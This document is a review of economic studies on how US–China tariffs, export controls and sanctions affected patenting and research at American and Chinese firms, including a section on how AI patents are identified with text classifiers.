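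Firms sometimes trade quantity for quality, or the reverse. *Quantity vs. Value* (Lie et al., 2025) found that American manufacturers facing Chinese imports filed more patents, but the patents were less valuable and made smaller technical advances. Competition would therefore appear to have helped or hurt those firms depending on whether researchers measured the number of patents or their value.

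The differences in dates do not show that innovation fell and then recovered, because each study found movement in only one direction, on a different measure. Ma and colleagues found that patent applications were still falling further behind in 2021. Yu and Wang found that patents became broader in 2021 and 2022, with no earlier fall in breadth.

Export controls may account for some of the positive results. Yu and Wang did not examine them or the Entity List, whereas Ma and colleagues adjusted for both. The effects of tariffs and export controls are hardest to separate in information and communications technology, where many firms faced tariffs and also risked losing American parts. Zhang, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *The positive impact of Sino-US trade friction on total factor productivity*, found that listed firms in this industry became more productive after the dispute began, partly by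 investing more in research. Chen, Zhang and Miao found less innovation in the same industry. A firm that has to replace American components may well spend more on research while producing fewer new inventions.

Li and colleagues' disagreement with Ma and colleagues over research spending remains unresolved. Li and colleagues give no figure for the increase in their abstract, and a small increase would be consistent with both studies. If the increase was large, the first thing to check is the choice of comparison group. Researchers could estimate the effect on the same firms twice, once by comparing firms within industries and once by comparing them across industries.

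## What did the tariffs do to innovation by American firms?

American firms in industries with larger tariff increases filed fewer patent applications in 2018 and 2019 than firms in other industries. It is less clear whether they did less research. Most of this evidence comes from one study, which ends too early to show whether filings recovered. The result is surprising because earlier research found that competition from Chinese imports had reduced American patenting, which suggests that tariffs on those imports would increase it.

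### Chinese competition before the tariffs

*Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied listed American manufacturers from 1991 to 2007, when Chinese exports were growing rapidly. For each industry, it measured how much imports from China grew relative to the size of the American market. Strong American demand could raise both imports and patents, so the study used only the import growth predicted by China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries.

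For each percentage point of the market that Chinese imports gained, firms produced about 1.4% fewer patents (margin of error 0.4% to 2.3%). Their worldwide sales fell by 0.8% and their research spending by 1.0%. Innovation shrank roughly in line with sales, as the market-size effect predicts. Patenting fell more at firms that were already less profitable and had less capital. Universities and government bodies working in the same technologies did not reduce their patenting, so a shortage of new ideas is unlikely to explain the decline.

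Autor and colleagues' result depends on accounting for earlier trends in patenting. Before Chinese imports surged, patenting was booming in computing but had stagnated in chemicals. Imports then grew much faster in computing. When Autor and colleagues ignored these differences, they found no clear effect. Any study that compares industries facing different tariffs can have the same problem.

Evidence from Europe seemed to show the opposite. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015) followed firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, firms in that industry filed 3.2% more patents. To check whether the imports were the cause, the researchers studied Europe's removal of import quotas on textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Imports grew most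 in industries where quotas had covered the most products, and firms in those industries increased their patenting. The effect was largest after three years.

But this result may come from the way the researchers handled small numbers. Many firms had no patents in a given year, so they added one to every count before taking logarithms. Campbell and Mau (2019), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, showed how this could distort the comparison. In the European data, average patents per textile firm fell by about 96% between 1996 and 2005, whether or not quotas had protected the firm:

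| Textile firms | Average patents, 1996 | Average patents, 2005 | Fall | Fall after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected by quotas until the 2000s | about 1 | 0.04 | 96% | 48% |
| Not protected by quotas | about 3 | 0.11 | 96% | 72% |

The firms that faced new Chinese competition seem to have done better only because they had fewer patents to begin with. When Campbell and Mau controlled for each firm's earlier level of patenting, the link with Chinese imports disappeared.

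Bloom and colleagues had also run a check that doesn't require adding one. *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"* (Campbell and Mau, 2021) reported coding errors in that check and found no significant link after correcting them. *A reply to Campbell and Mau* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2021) pointed out that patenting was only one of the original nine results. The others concerned productivity, computer use, and the growth of technologically advanced firms at the expense of the rest. The European evidence for more patents is therefore weak, though Chinese competition may still have made European firms more productive.

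The American evidence is not unanimous either, since Lie's study found more patents, though less valuable ones, at manufacturers facing Chinese imports.

Even if Chinese competition did reduce American patenting, a tariff on Chinese goods would not necessarily reverse the decline, because customers can buy from Vietnam or Mexico instead. *Trade Protection, Stock Market Returns, and Welfare* (Amiti, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found that tariffs helped protected American firms only when they covered all the main foreign suppliers of a product. Tariffs on China alone had little effect on those firms or even hurt them. The Section 301 tariffs applied only to China. Tariffs also made imported parts more expensive, and they could not bring back research teams that had broken up years earlier.

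### Patents and research spending after 2018

Zhang, an economist at the University of Tokyo, compared listed American firms in industries that received larger and smaller tariff increases in 2018. Her main sample runs from 2013 to 2019. She averaged the American tariffs for each industry, did the same for the tariffs that other countries imposed in retaliation, and controlled for the size of each firm. Her estimates are for one unit of tariff, presumably one percentage point:

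| Outcome | American import tariffs | Foreign retaliatory tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications, same year | −3.8% | +1.6% |
| Patent applications, following year | −5.2% | +1.3% (unclear) |
| Research spending, same year | −0.2% (unclear) | −0.5% (unclear) |
| Research spending, following year | −0.4% (unclear) | +0.1% (unclear) |

In most industries, the average tariff rose only slightly in 2018, because the average covers imports from every country. Zhang estimates the increase at about 0.3% in industries whose patents cite relatively few earlier patents and 0.6% in the others. With increases of that size, these effects mean that firms lost between 1% and 2% of their patent applications.

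Zhang's estimates per percentage point may be too high because she measured only the 2018 tariff increases but counted patents from both 2018 and 2019. The United States raised many of the same tariffs again in 2019, so her estimates could include some of the effect of those later increases. Amiti and colleagues calculate that the average tariff on all American imports rose by about 4 percentage points over the two years.

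Zhang's results for research spending depend on the controls. Without controls for firm size and industry characteristics, research spending fell by a statistically significant 2.4% for each unit of import tariff. With them, the estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error from a 1.2% fall to a 0.8% rise. But a tariff can make a firm smaller. Suppose a firm loses a tenth of its staff because its parts cost more, and cuts its research by a tenth as well. Controlling for staff numbers would attribute the research cut to the firm's size and show no effect of the tariff. The near-zero estimate therefore does not show that the tariffs left research spending unchanged.

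The quick fall in patents also may not mean that firms invented less. Patents lag behind research, so most applications from 2018 and 2019 came from work that firms had started before the tariffs. Firms could have been saving money by not filing patents on inventions they already had. Zhang found no significant difference in patenting trends before 2018, which makes an earlier decline less likely, but she had only a few years to compare.

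Her results cannot isolate the effects of the dispute with China. The American tariffs include those on steel, aluminium, solar panels and washing machines from other countries, and the retaliatory tariffs include those of the European Union, Canada and Mexico. Some firms in the sample also sold technology that came under export controls, so they could have lost Chinese customers because of those controls rather than the tariffs.

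Zhang's estimates also can't show whether any drop in patenting was later reversed. She ended the main sample in 2019 to exclude the effects of the pandemic, which leaves only two years of data after the first tariffs.

### Why did some industries lose more patents?

Zhang also compared industries by how many earlier patents their patents cite. She treats frequent citation as a sign of strong knowledge spillovers, where firms learn a lot from one another's inventions. For each unit of import tariff, firms in high-spillover industries lost about 6% more patent applications than firms in other industries, but for each unit of retaliatory tariff, they gained about 6% more.

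These two differences cancel out almost exactly. If both tariffs rose by one unit, firms would lose about 3% of their applications whether spillovers were strong or weak. This can happen when two tariffs tend to rise in the same industries, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. Zhang presented revised estimates at a conference, in which she no longer allowed the effect of retaliation to vary between industries. The extra loss from import tariffs then shrank to between 2.4% and 2.7%.

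Industries with frequent citations are also not necessarily high-tech. In the revised data, medical equipment ranks highest, followed by clothing and tobacco, while car parts are near the bottom. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether tariffs did more harm in high-tech industries.

To explain why spillovers matter, Zhang built a model in which a few large firms do research and many small ones only imitate. A large firm's technology, $z$, changes over time as follows:

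$$\dot z = z^{1-\alpha}S^{\alpha}l^{\beta} - \delta z$$

Here $l$ is the number of researchers it employs, $S$ is the knowledge it picks up from other large firms, and $\delta$ is the rate at which its technology goes out of date. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much outside knowledge and its own researchers contribute.

Shared knowledge has two opposite effects on a large firm. It can learn from other large firms, so it needs less research of its own. But small firms learn too, which lowers their costs and lets them take its customers, so it has to keep improving to protect its profits. The second effect is stronger when

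$$\nu(\sigma-1) > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\nu$ measures how easily small firms learn from large ones, and $\sigma$ how readily customers switch between products. In that case, strong spillovers make research react more to a change in tariffs. Otherwise they make it react less.

In the revised version, the left side is 0.476 for the United States and the right side is 0.076, so strong spillovers should amplify the effect of tariffs. For China, the figures are 0.072 and 0.108, so strong spillovers should weaken the effect. The prediction for China matches Zhang's finding that when China cut its own tariffs after joining the World Trade Organization, Chinese firms patented more, but the increase was smaller in high-spillover industries.

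Market power enters the model through prices. A large firm sets its price $p$ relative to its cost $c$ according to its share of the market, $s$:

$$\frac{p}{c} = \frac{\sigma-(\sigma-\gamma)s}{\sigma-(\sigma-\gamma)s-1}$$

The constant $\gamma$ measures how strongly total demand for the industry's products responds to their prices. With Zhang's values for the United States, $\sigma = 2.30$ and $\gamma = 1.25$, a firm with a tiny market share charges 1.77 times its cost, and a firm with half the market charges 2.29 times. Zhang argues that firms with more market power also react more strongly to changes in trade costs. In her revised data, firms with above-median market shares lost an extra 2.3% to 2.5% of their applications for each unit of import tariff. Autor and colleagues, by contrast, found that Chinese competition harmed weaker firms most, so tariffs and import competition seem to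 have affected different firms.

The American data barely support the model. The estimate behind $\nu$ for the United States is 0.100, with a standard error of 0.251. If the true value were below about 0.016, the model would predict that spillovers weaken the effect of tariffs instead of amplifying it. The model's predictions explain only 2% of the variation between American industries, compared with 44% for Chinese ones. Zhang attributes the poor fit to the small number of American industries and the short period after the tariffs.

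In the full paper, the model also predicts that import tariffs raise American innovation by 10% in low-spillover industries and 17% in high-spillover ones, although the regressions show a fall in patenting. The policy advice also differs between the two versions. To even out the tariffs' effects, the full paper's calculations transfer money to low-spillover industries, while the revised calculations transfer it to high-spillover ones.

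### Investment and the tariffs of 2025 and 2026

Other evidence that the tariffs hurt American companies concerns investment and share prices rather than research. Amiti, Kong and Weinstein (2020), in *The Investment Cost of the U.S.-China Trade War*, estimated that the tariffs had reduced American investment growth by 0.3 percentage points by the end of 2019, and forecast a further reduction of 1.6 points by the end of 2020. The pandemic then disrupted investment, so that forecast is hard to check.

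Their later study, with Gomez, replaces this work and uses share price reactions to tariff announcements. The researchers identified 11 days in 2018 and 2019 when investors first learned of tariffs that later took effect. American share prices fell by a total of 11.5% on those days, a loss of $4.2 trillion, and did not recover in the following week. Companies that imported from China, exported to it or sold goods there lost more than others.

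Companies whose share prices fell more on the announcement days later had lower profits, sales, employment and investment, which makes it less likely that investors had simply panicked. Investors seem to have expected lasting damage to productivity. In the researchers' model, the immediate effect of higher prices explains only a small part of the fall in share prices, and most of the rest comes from lower productivity and later price changes. Slower innovation could be one cause of lower productivity, but so could worse parts or less efficient suppliers, and share prices don't show which.

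Investment is an imperfect guide to research. Firms are slower to cut research because engineers are hard to replace, so the tariffs could have reduced investment more than research.

Amiti and colleagues found that share prices fell by a similar total on the days of major tariff increases in 2025 and 2026, and rose sharply on days when the government eased tariffs. These movements measure investors' expectations rather than companies' research spending.

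The effect of the 2025 tariffs on research will be harder to measure than that of the 2018 tariffs. Companies report research spending by the year, but the average American tariff on Chinese goods more than quadrupled in April 2025 and fell most of the way back in May. A company that froze its research budget in April and restored it in June might show almost no change in its annual accounts.

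## Did export controls and sanctions affect innovation differently from tariffs?

Export controls seem to have affected innovation differently from tariffs, though studies disagree about patents. Chinese firms that the US sanctioned through its Entity List did not clearly change their research spending. One study found that these firms filed fewer patents and another found that they filed more, but both found signs of lower patent quality. Chinese firms that could supply substitutes for American goods patented more. The studies that followed sanctioned firms for several years do not report a dip followed by a recovery.

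### Losing suppliers instead of customers

A tariff drives away a Chinese exporter's customers, while an export control cuts a firm off from its suppliers. A firm that can't replace an American chip, machine or design program has to redesign its product or abandon it, and may lose customers as well as a source of foreign knowledge.

Export controls also bring new customers to Chinese firms that can make substitutes. China's tariffs on American goods do this too, and Ma and colleagues found that the protected firms filed more patents. But a buyer can pay a tariff and keep using American chips, which it cannot do if the US government refuses an export licence. Export controls should therefore do more than tariffs to harm firms that need American goods and to help firms that can make substitutes.

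### Which firms does the US government sanction?

The effect of sanctions is hard to measure because officials choose which firms to sanction partly for their technological strength. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found that firms on the Entity List had filed an average of 81 patents a year between 2006 and 2017, compared with 14 for other Chinese firms. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that more productive firms and those with larger subsidies were also more likely to be sanctioned.

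Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is a good example of the problem. According to Hayakawa and Yang, it spent 101.5 billion yuan on research in 2018, the year before the US government sanctioned it, and 161.5 billion in 2022. This looks like a vigorous response. But Huawei's research spending grew by about 12% a year over that period, compared with 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. (Growth often slows as a company gets larger, so this doesn't prove that sanctions reduced its research either.)

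Comparing strong sanctioned firms with average unsanctioned ones can make a harmful sanction look helpful. Suppose a leading firm files 80 patents a year before sanctions and 105 afterward, but would have reached 120 without them. Over the same period, an average unsanctioned firm goes from 14 to 17. The leading firm's patenting grows by 31% and the average firm's by 21%, so sanctions appear to have raised patenting, even though they cut the leading firm's by an eighth.

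Cao and colleagues, and Hayakawa and Yang, deal with this by matching. They estimate each firm's chance of being sanctioned from its characteristics, then compare sanctioned firms with others that had a similar chance. Matching accounts for differences that appear in the data, but not for what officials knew from intelligence reports. For example, if the Chinese government was already planning to fund the sanctioned firms, their research would have grown even without sanctions.

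Matching can also hide some of the harm, because patent counts vary from year to year. An ordinary firm that files 80 patents in one year has probably had an unusually good year and will file fewer the next, while a leading firm may file 80 every year. Cao and colleagues reduce this problem by matching on a firm's accumulated patents as well as its most recent ones.

### Patents at sanctioned firms

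Cao and colleagues studied firms that the US government sanctioned between 2013 and 2019. After matching, the sanctioned firms had about 31 patents a year and the comparison firms about 28. After the sanctions, the sanctioned firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison firms. The loss was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them.

Patent applications to offices other than China's fell by about 16%. The drop may partly reflect lost foreign sales, since a firm that can no longer sell its phones in Europe has less reason to patent them there.

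The size of the overall loss is uncertain. Cao and colleagues also used a method that avoids comparing newly sanctioned firms with firms already under sanctions, and found a loss of 24%. They describe the two results as consistent, and the margins of error overlap (5% to 14% for the first method, 6% to 38% for the second), but the second estimate is more than twice as large.

The event study covers the five years before and after each firm's sanction. Sanctioned and comparison firms followed similar trends before the sanction. Afterwards, total patent applications fell slightly. High-tech patents also fell, with the decline becoming larger and statistically significant two years after the sanction, and Cao and colleagues report no recovery.

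However, their data could hardly show such an effect for firms sanctioned during the trade dispute. The patent records are as of spring 2022, so they miss many applications filed after autumn 2020. For a firm sanctioned in 2019, they are complete for little more than a year after the sanction. The estimates for four and five years after a sanction come from firms that the US government sanctioned before 2018.

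The loss came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. These firms filed about 19% fewer patents, while sanctioned firms without American collaborators filed about 56% more. These figures average out to a 10% loss only if roughly five sixths of the sanctioned firms had American collaborators, so the 56% rise is based on a small group of firms. The rise also came largely from firms filing in more years than before. Among firms that filed at least one patent in a given year, those without American collaborators showed no clear change in how many they filed. The revised version of the study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) says the loss came "primarily" from firms with American collaborators, where the first version said "entirely".

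Sanctioned firms worked with fewer American inventors afterwards, so lost collaboration is a plausible cause. But firms with American partners may also have depended more on American parts, and they were more exposed to the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage, which discouraged joint research. Cao and colleagues controlled for changes that affected every firm in a sector, but this does not account for pressure that fell mainly on firms with American partners.

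Patent applications hardly changed at sanctioned firms in the top 10% of their industry by accumulated patents, but fell by about 15% at other sanctioned firms. Sanctioned firms' applications also fell less in sectors where Chinese technology was closer to American technology, as the escape-competition effect would predict. Cao and colleagues measured this closeness as the Chinese share of all patents that Chinese and American firms had filed in Europe, Japan and the United States. Their estimates imply that the decline disappears when that share reaches about 20%.

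### Research spending and patent quality

Sanctioned firms' research spending seems to have held steady, at least at first. Hayakawa and Yang followed publicly traded manufacturers and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022 and found no clear change in research spending in the year of a sanction or the year after. Research spending did not clearly change relative to assets or income either. The sanctioned firms' assets shrank by about 6%, though a second method did not confirm this.

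State support may explain why sanctioned firms did not cut research. Government subsidies to them rose by about 23% in the year of the sanction. Hayakawa and Yang also found that firms built up larger inventories if US officials decide their licence applications case by case. Most firms' applications are normally refused, and these firms received more subsidies. Stockpiles eventually run out, and the rise in subsidies did not last beyond the first year, so research could still have fallen later.

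Hayakawa and Yang may also have missed some of the effect because they counted every publicly traded company in a sanctioned group as sanctioned. American restrictions did not automatically extend to a sanctioned firm's subsidiaries and sister companies, so some of these companies could still buy American goods.

*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that sanctions raised the research intensity of sanctioned manufacturers by 16.58% the following year. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that findings like this may come from shrinking assets, because several studies divide research spending by assets instead of sales. But if assets fall by 6% and research spending stays the same, the ratio rises by only $1/0.94 - 1 \approx 6.4\%$. The rest could be a real increase in research, or growth that strong firms would have achieved anyway.

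*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) reports the opposite result from Cao and colleagues on the number of patents. Among publicly traded Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023, sanctioned firms filed about 28% more applications for invention patents than other firms after a sanction. But the share of their applications that led to a patent within 18 months fell by 3.6 percentage points (the average across all firms was about 9%). Both changes appeared soon after the sanction and lasted for the next three years.

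The extra applications came too quickly to be mainly the result of new research. Firms may have filed patents on work they had already done, or split inventions across more applications. The study also suggests that some firms filed patents to show the government that they were trying to innovate. If applications rose by 28% and research spending did not change, as Hayakawa and Yang found, firms spent about 22% less on research per application.

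The study's evidence does not establish its claim that firms invested more in research. Firms filed more patent applications per million yuan of research spending, but that ratio would also rise if they filed more on the same budget. Research staff also made up a larger share of employees, but that share can rise when a firm cuts other jobs.

A fast grant is an imperfect sign of quality. China's patent office gives priority to applications in favoured industries, and the fall in fast grants occurred mainly in technologies outside the government's digital economy programme. State-owned firms accounted for most of the fall. A sanctioned firm might also avoid a fast grant because it makes the invention public sooner. But the share of applications that were ever granted also fell, by about 8 percentage points, which is harder to explain by secrecy.

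| Study | Firms sanctioned in | Treatment of selection | Patent applications | Research spending | Years followed after sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 2013–2019 | Matching | 10% lower | Not measured | Up to 5 |
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2018–2022 | Matching | Not measured | No clear change | 1 |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | 2018–2023 | Checks on earlier trends | 28% higher | No direct estimate | At least 3 |

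The different sanction dates may explain part of the disagreement over patent numbers, since the later sanctions came when the Chinese government was emphasizing self-reliance more. Selection may explain more, because *Trading Quality for Quantity?* compares sanctioned firms with all other manufacturers without matching them. The two groups followed similar trends before the sanctions, but strong firms could still have pulled ahead later for other reasons. Cao and colleagues' matched comparison is therefore better evidence on the number of patents. The two studies agree more closely on patent quality.

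### Chinese firms that supply substitutes

An older US rule provides a better test of selection because it restricted products instead of naming firms. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies controls that the US government imposed in 2007 on goods with possible military uses in China. Officials proposed 77 product categories and then dropped 18. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only from the 18 dropped categories.

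The restrictions cut affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so they did not fully replace American suppliers with other foreign ones. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. These increases began quickly, with no initial dip, and grew over time. They came mainly from firms not owned by the state.

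Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in related technologies rose by 361% from a low starting point, while their other applications did not clearly change. Firms that had lost imports patented more across many technologies, but the Chinese suppliers focused on the goods that customers could no longer buy from the United States.

These results conflict with those of Yu, Wang and Zhang, who found that export controls reduced patenting before 2018. Liu, Liu and colleagues have a more convincing, though imperfect, comparison group. Officials dropped products partly because they had less military value, and the Chinese government may already have been supporting research on products with more military value. The researchers also counted a firm as affected if it imported both restricted and dropped products, so the affected group probably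 included more firms with a wide range of imports. They adjusted for earlier sales growth, research and patenting, which should remove some of these differences.

The 2007 rule was also much narrower than the later sanctions. The affected firms could still buy most American technology and work with American researchers, which would have made it easier to develop substitutes.

More recent sanctions also seem to have helped some suppliers. Cao and colleagues identified 40 technical fields in which sanctioned firms were important, and used citations to trace how other fields were linked to them. Unsanctioned Chinese firms in the 40 fields filed about 7% fewer patents. Firms that built on technology from the 40 fields filed about 5% fewer if 10% of their own field's citations went to those fields. But firms that supplied technology to the 40 fields filed about 5% more if those fields accounted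 for 10% of the citations their own field received. These last two estimates are only just statistically significant, and high-tech patents showed no clear change in either direction.

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, similarly found that sanctioned firms and firms that used their technology did worse, while firms that supplied technology to the sanctioned fields became more productive and produced more original inventions. A recovery in Chinese innovation could therefore come from firms other than those that first suffered.

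### Chip companies outside China

Export controls also take Chinese customers away from American companies, which could reduce American research through the market-size effect. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no sign of this among 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries. The study sorted the companies by whether their managers had told investors that controls affected them, then compared the companies' research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls.

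| Event | Research spending, affected companies | Research spending, unaffected companies | Patent applications, affected companies | Patent applications, unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei sanctions, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% | +21% | +12% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | Not yet available | Not yet available |

The figures for 2022 do not show that export controls encouraged research. The controls covered the most advanced AI chips, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as CSIS acknowledges. They might have increased research even more without the controls. CSIS did not adjust for the boom or test whether the affected companies and the comparison group had been growing at the same rate beforehand.

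The sample also favours companies that did well, because all 30 were in a leading chip share index in September 2024, at the end of the period. Companies that had shrunk or gone out of business by then were less likely to be included. CSIS shows that large, successful chip companies kept expanding their research, but it does not rule out harm from the controls.

CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study in which American suppliers lost revenue, profits, bank credit and jobs after export controls and generally did not find new customers. But the study covers controls since 1997 across all industries, so its average results may not apply to chip companies during the AI boom.

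The losses may also have grown since the CSIS comparison ended. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, models how American chip research would change if companies lost a quarter, half or all of their Chinese revenue. Those losses are assumptions, so the model can't show how much revenue companies actually lost or whether AI demand elsewhere made up for it.

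Cao and colleagues found no overall change in patenting by American firms in the fields where sanctioned Chinese firms were important. American firms that had previously worked with Chinese collaborators filed about 6% fewer patents, and the others filed about 23% more. These figures average out to no change only if about four fifths of the American firms had Chinese collaborators. That seems unlikely, so the sizes of the two effects are doubtful.

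### A model in which both countries lose technology

The effects on the two countries are connected, because the sales that pay for American research also carry knowledge to China. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, a Peking University working paper, put both effects into one economic model. Leaving out constants, the knowledge that a Chinese industry gains from an American one is

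$$K = s^{0.307} \times R^{0.9}$$

where $s$ is the American industry's share of what the Chinese industry buys and $R$ is the amount of research in the American industry. If the share halves and American research stays the same, the Chinese industry gains about 19% less knowledge from it.

The researchers model export controls as a 30% tax on American exports to China in six sectors with possible military uses. In computers and electronics, where buyers switch suppliers fairly easily, such a tax would cut American sales by about three quarters relative to Chinese goods, before wages and other prices adjust. Under the researchers' formula, Chinese industries would then gain about 35% less knowledge from those American goods. Their total loss of technology would be much smaller, because they also learn from their own research and from other countries.

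| Sector | Chinese research | Chinese technology | American research | American technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.2% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0% | −1.1% | −1.0% | −0.2% |
| Machinery | +0.4% | −0.7% | −2.0% | −0.4% |
| Chemicals | +0.8% | −0.9% | −2.2% | −0.4% |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0% | −1.2% | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| Transport equipment other than cars | +7.2% | +0.8% | −4.2% | −0.8% |

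American research falls in all six sectors because American firms sell less in China. Chinese research rises clearly in only three sectors, and it falls in computers and electronics, the sector that includes chips. Ma, Wang and Zhu nevertheless say that it rises in most sectors, because Chinese firms face less American competition. Real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

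In the model, tariffs affect American technology differently. A 30% American tariff on Chinese goods, combined with a retaliatory 10% Chinese tariff, improves average American technology by 2.9% and worsens Chinese technology by 2.5%. Zhang found that American firms filed fewer patents after the 2018 tariffs, so the predicted American gain needs more support from data.

Several assumptions affect these results. The researchers estimated the link between trade and knowledge from patent citations across many countries and industries. That link may differ for advanced chips, where a firm can read an American patent but still be unable to make the product. Refusing a licence doesn't raise money for the US government as a tax would, so the model probably understates the American loss of income. It also leaves out the subsidies that Chinese firms received after sanctions. Because it compares long-run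 outcomes with and without the controls, it can't show whether innovation would first fall and then recover.

### The chip controls since October 2022

The October 2022 controls restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and some chip-making equipment to buyers throughout China, including firms that were not on the Entity List. The US government expanded them in October 2023 and revised its export rules again in December 2024. These controls make the usual comparison between sanctioned and unsanctioned firms less informative, because if both lose access to a chip, the difference between them no longer measures the full effect of the controls.

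*Trading Quality for Quantity?* covers patents filed up to the end of 2023. It estimates that applications at sanctioned firms rose by 28% over the whole period, or 24% using data only up to 2021. These estimates give no sign that applications collapsed after the chip controls of October 2022, but the study does not estimate the effect of those controls separately. If Chinese patents respond to a shock after two to five years, as French ones did, most of the effect would appear between 2024 and 2027.

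Data on software development are available much sooner. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) measures how often developers copied AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around each round of controls. It compares these projects with other software and uses the time of day to estimate where developers were. But other events can cause sudden changes in copying. For instance, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls gave developers everywhere a reason to copy AI projects.

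The long-run effect also depends on how much Chinese innovation still relies on American knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* found no clear fall in patent filings by Chinese applicants or those from other countries in the restricted fields where American applicants cut their filings in China. Chinese firms can still read patents that American companies file in the United States, so fewer American filings in China do not necessarily mean less knowledge reaches them.

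*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) examines this reliance more directly by matching scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to those in 38 million research papers. It then calculates how many of the shared phrases appear in papers from each country. Earlier studies usually relied on the 1% of Chinese patents that firms had also filed in the United States, so the new measure covers far more of Chinese innovation. However, it can't show whether a firm has the equipment to turn an idea into a working chip.

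## What happened to AI and semiconductor patenting after the 2018–2019 tariffs?

Chinese AI patents multiplied during and after the 2018–2019 tariffs, and chip patents also grew strongly. This growth alone does not show what effect the tariffs had, and nobody appears to have compared the AI or chip patents of firms that faced high tariffs with those of similar firms that did not. The claim that patenting dipped and then rebounded is therefore untested for these technologies. Researchers have found that, from 2018, American and Chinese applicants seem to have filed fewer patents in each other's countries in certain fields.

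### Finding the AI patents

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so researchers have to find AI patents by their wording. The US Patent and Trademark Office published a dataset of AI patents that it had built with an older kind of neural network, trained on patents that people had labelled by hand. Fang and colleagues report that this network had a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%. The two measures are

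$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of AI patents it correctly flagged, $FP$ the number of other patents it flagged by mistake, and $FN$ the number of AI patents it missed. So most of the patents it flagged had nothing to do with AI, and it missed most of those that did.

The network's accuracy, the share of all patents it labelled correctly, was 87%. That sounds respectable, but most patents are not about AI. The three figures together imply that AI patents made up about 11% of the test sample, so a program that labelled every patent "not AI" would have been right 89% of the time. (The figures describe the first version of the dataset. The office updated it later without publishing comparable ones.)

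Fang and colleagues started instead from PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on the text of a very large collection of patents. They trained it further on the same hand-labelled examples, with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of eight subfields, such as machine learning, speech, computer vision and planning. They dropped one subfield, evolutionary computation, because it had too few examples. A patent counts as AI if at least one of the other seven classifiers flags it. Precision was 97% and recall was 91% on examples held back for testing.

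More accurate classification makes a drop in AI patenting easier to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 AI patents, and their number falls by 20% while other patents stay level. The office's network would flag 375 of the original AI patents and about 550 other patents, so its count would fall from 925 to 850, or only 8%. The new classifier's count would fall by about 19%.

The 97% figure is probably too optimistic for the full set of patents. One in five of the test patents was about AI. If the new classifier made mistakes at the same rate in a set where only 3% of patents were about AI, its precision would be about 80%. Fang and colleagues also had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test it on. They checked it indirectly and found that the Chinese patents it flagged cited American AI patents more, and shared more vocabulary with them, than other Chinese patents did.

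The paper's definition of AI is also very broad. It covers about a fifth of all recent patents in both countries, and the paper's example of a planning patent is a controller that adjusts a computer chip's fan and cooling. A change in the total number of AI patents may therefore have little to do with the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### Is there a dip in AI patents?

| | Chinese patent office | US patent office |
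|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 |
| AI patents granted in 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 |
| AI share of all patents, 2014 | 3% | 15% |
| AI share of all patents, 2023 | 20.5% | 21.2% |

Fang and colleagues report that AI patenting in China grew rapidly and did not fall around the time of the tariffs. China overtook the United States in yearly AI patents around 2020, and in 2023 it granted 28% of its total for the 14 years studied. A temporary slowdown in growth is harder to rule out, because they chart the yearly counts but give exact figures for only a few years.

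They also count patents by grant year, typically about two years after the application, which blurs any dip in applications. In the invented example below, applications grow by 30% a year except in 2019, when they don't grow at all. The office grants 20% of patents one year after the application, 50% after two years and 30% after three.

| Year | Applications | Growth | Grants | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
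| 2018 | 169 | 30% | 99 | 30% |
| 2019 | 169 | 0% | 129 | 30% |
| 2020 | 220 | 30% | 157 | 22% |
| 2021 | 286 | 30% | 179 | 14% |
| 2022 | 371 | 30% | 218 | 22% |

A full year without growth in patent applications slows the growth of grants, most of all two years later, but never makes grants fall. Researchers looking for a tariff effect would have to sort the AI patents by application date.

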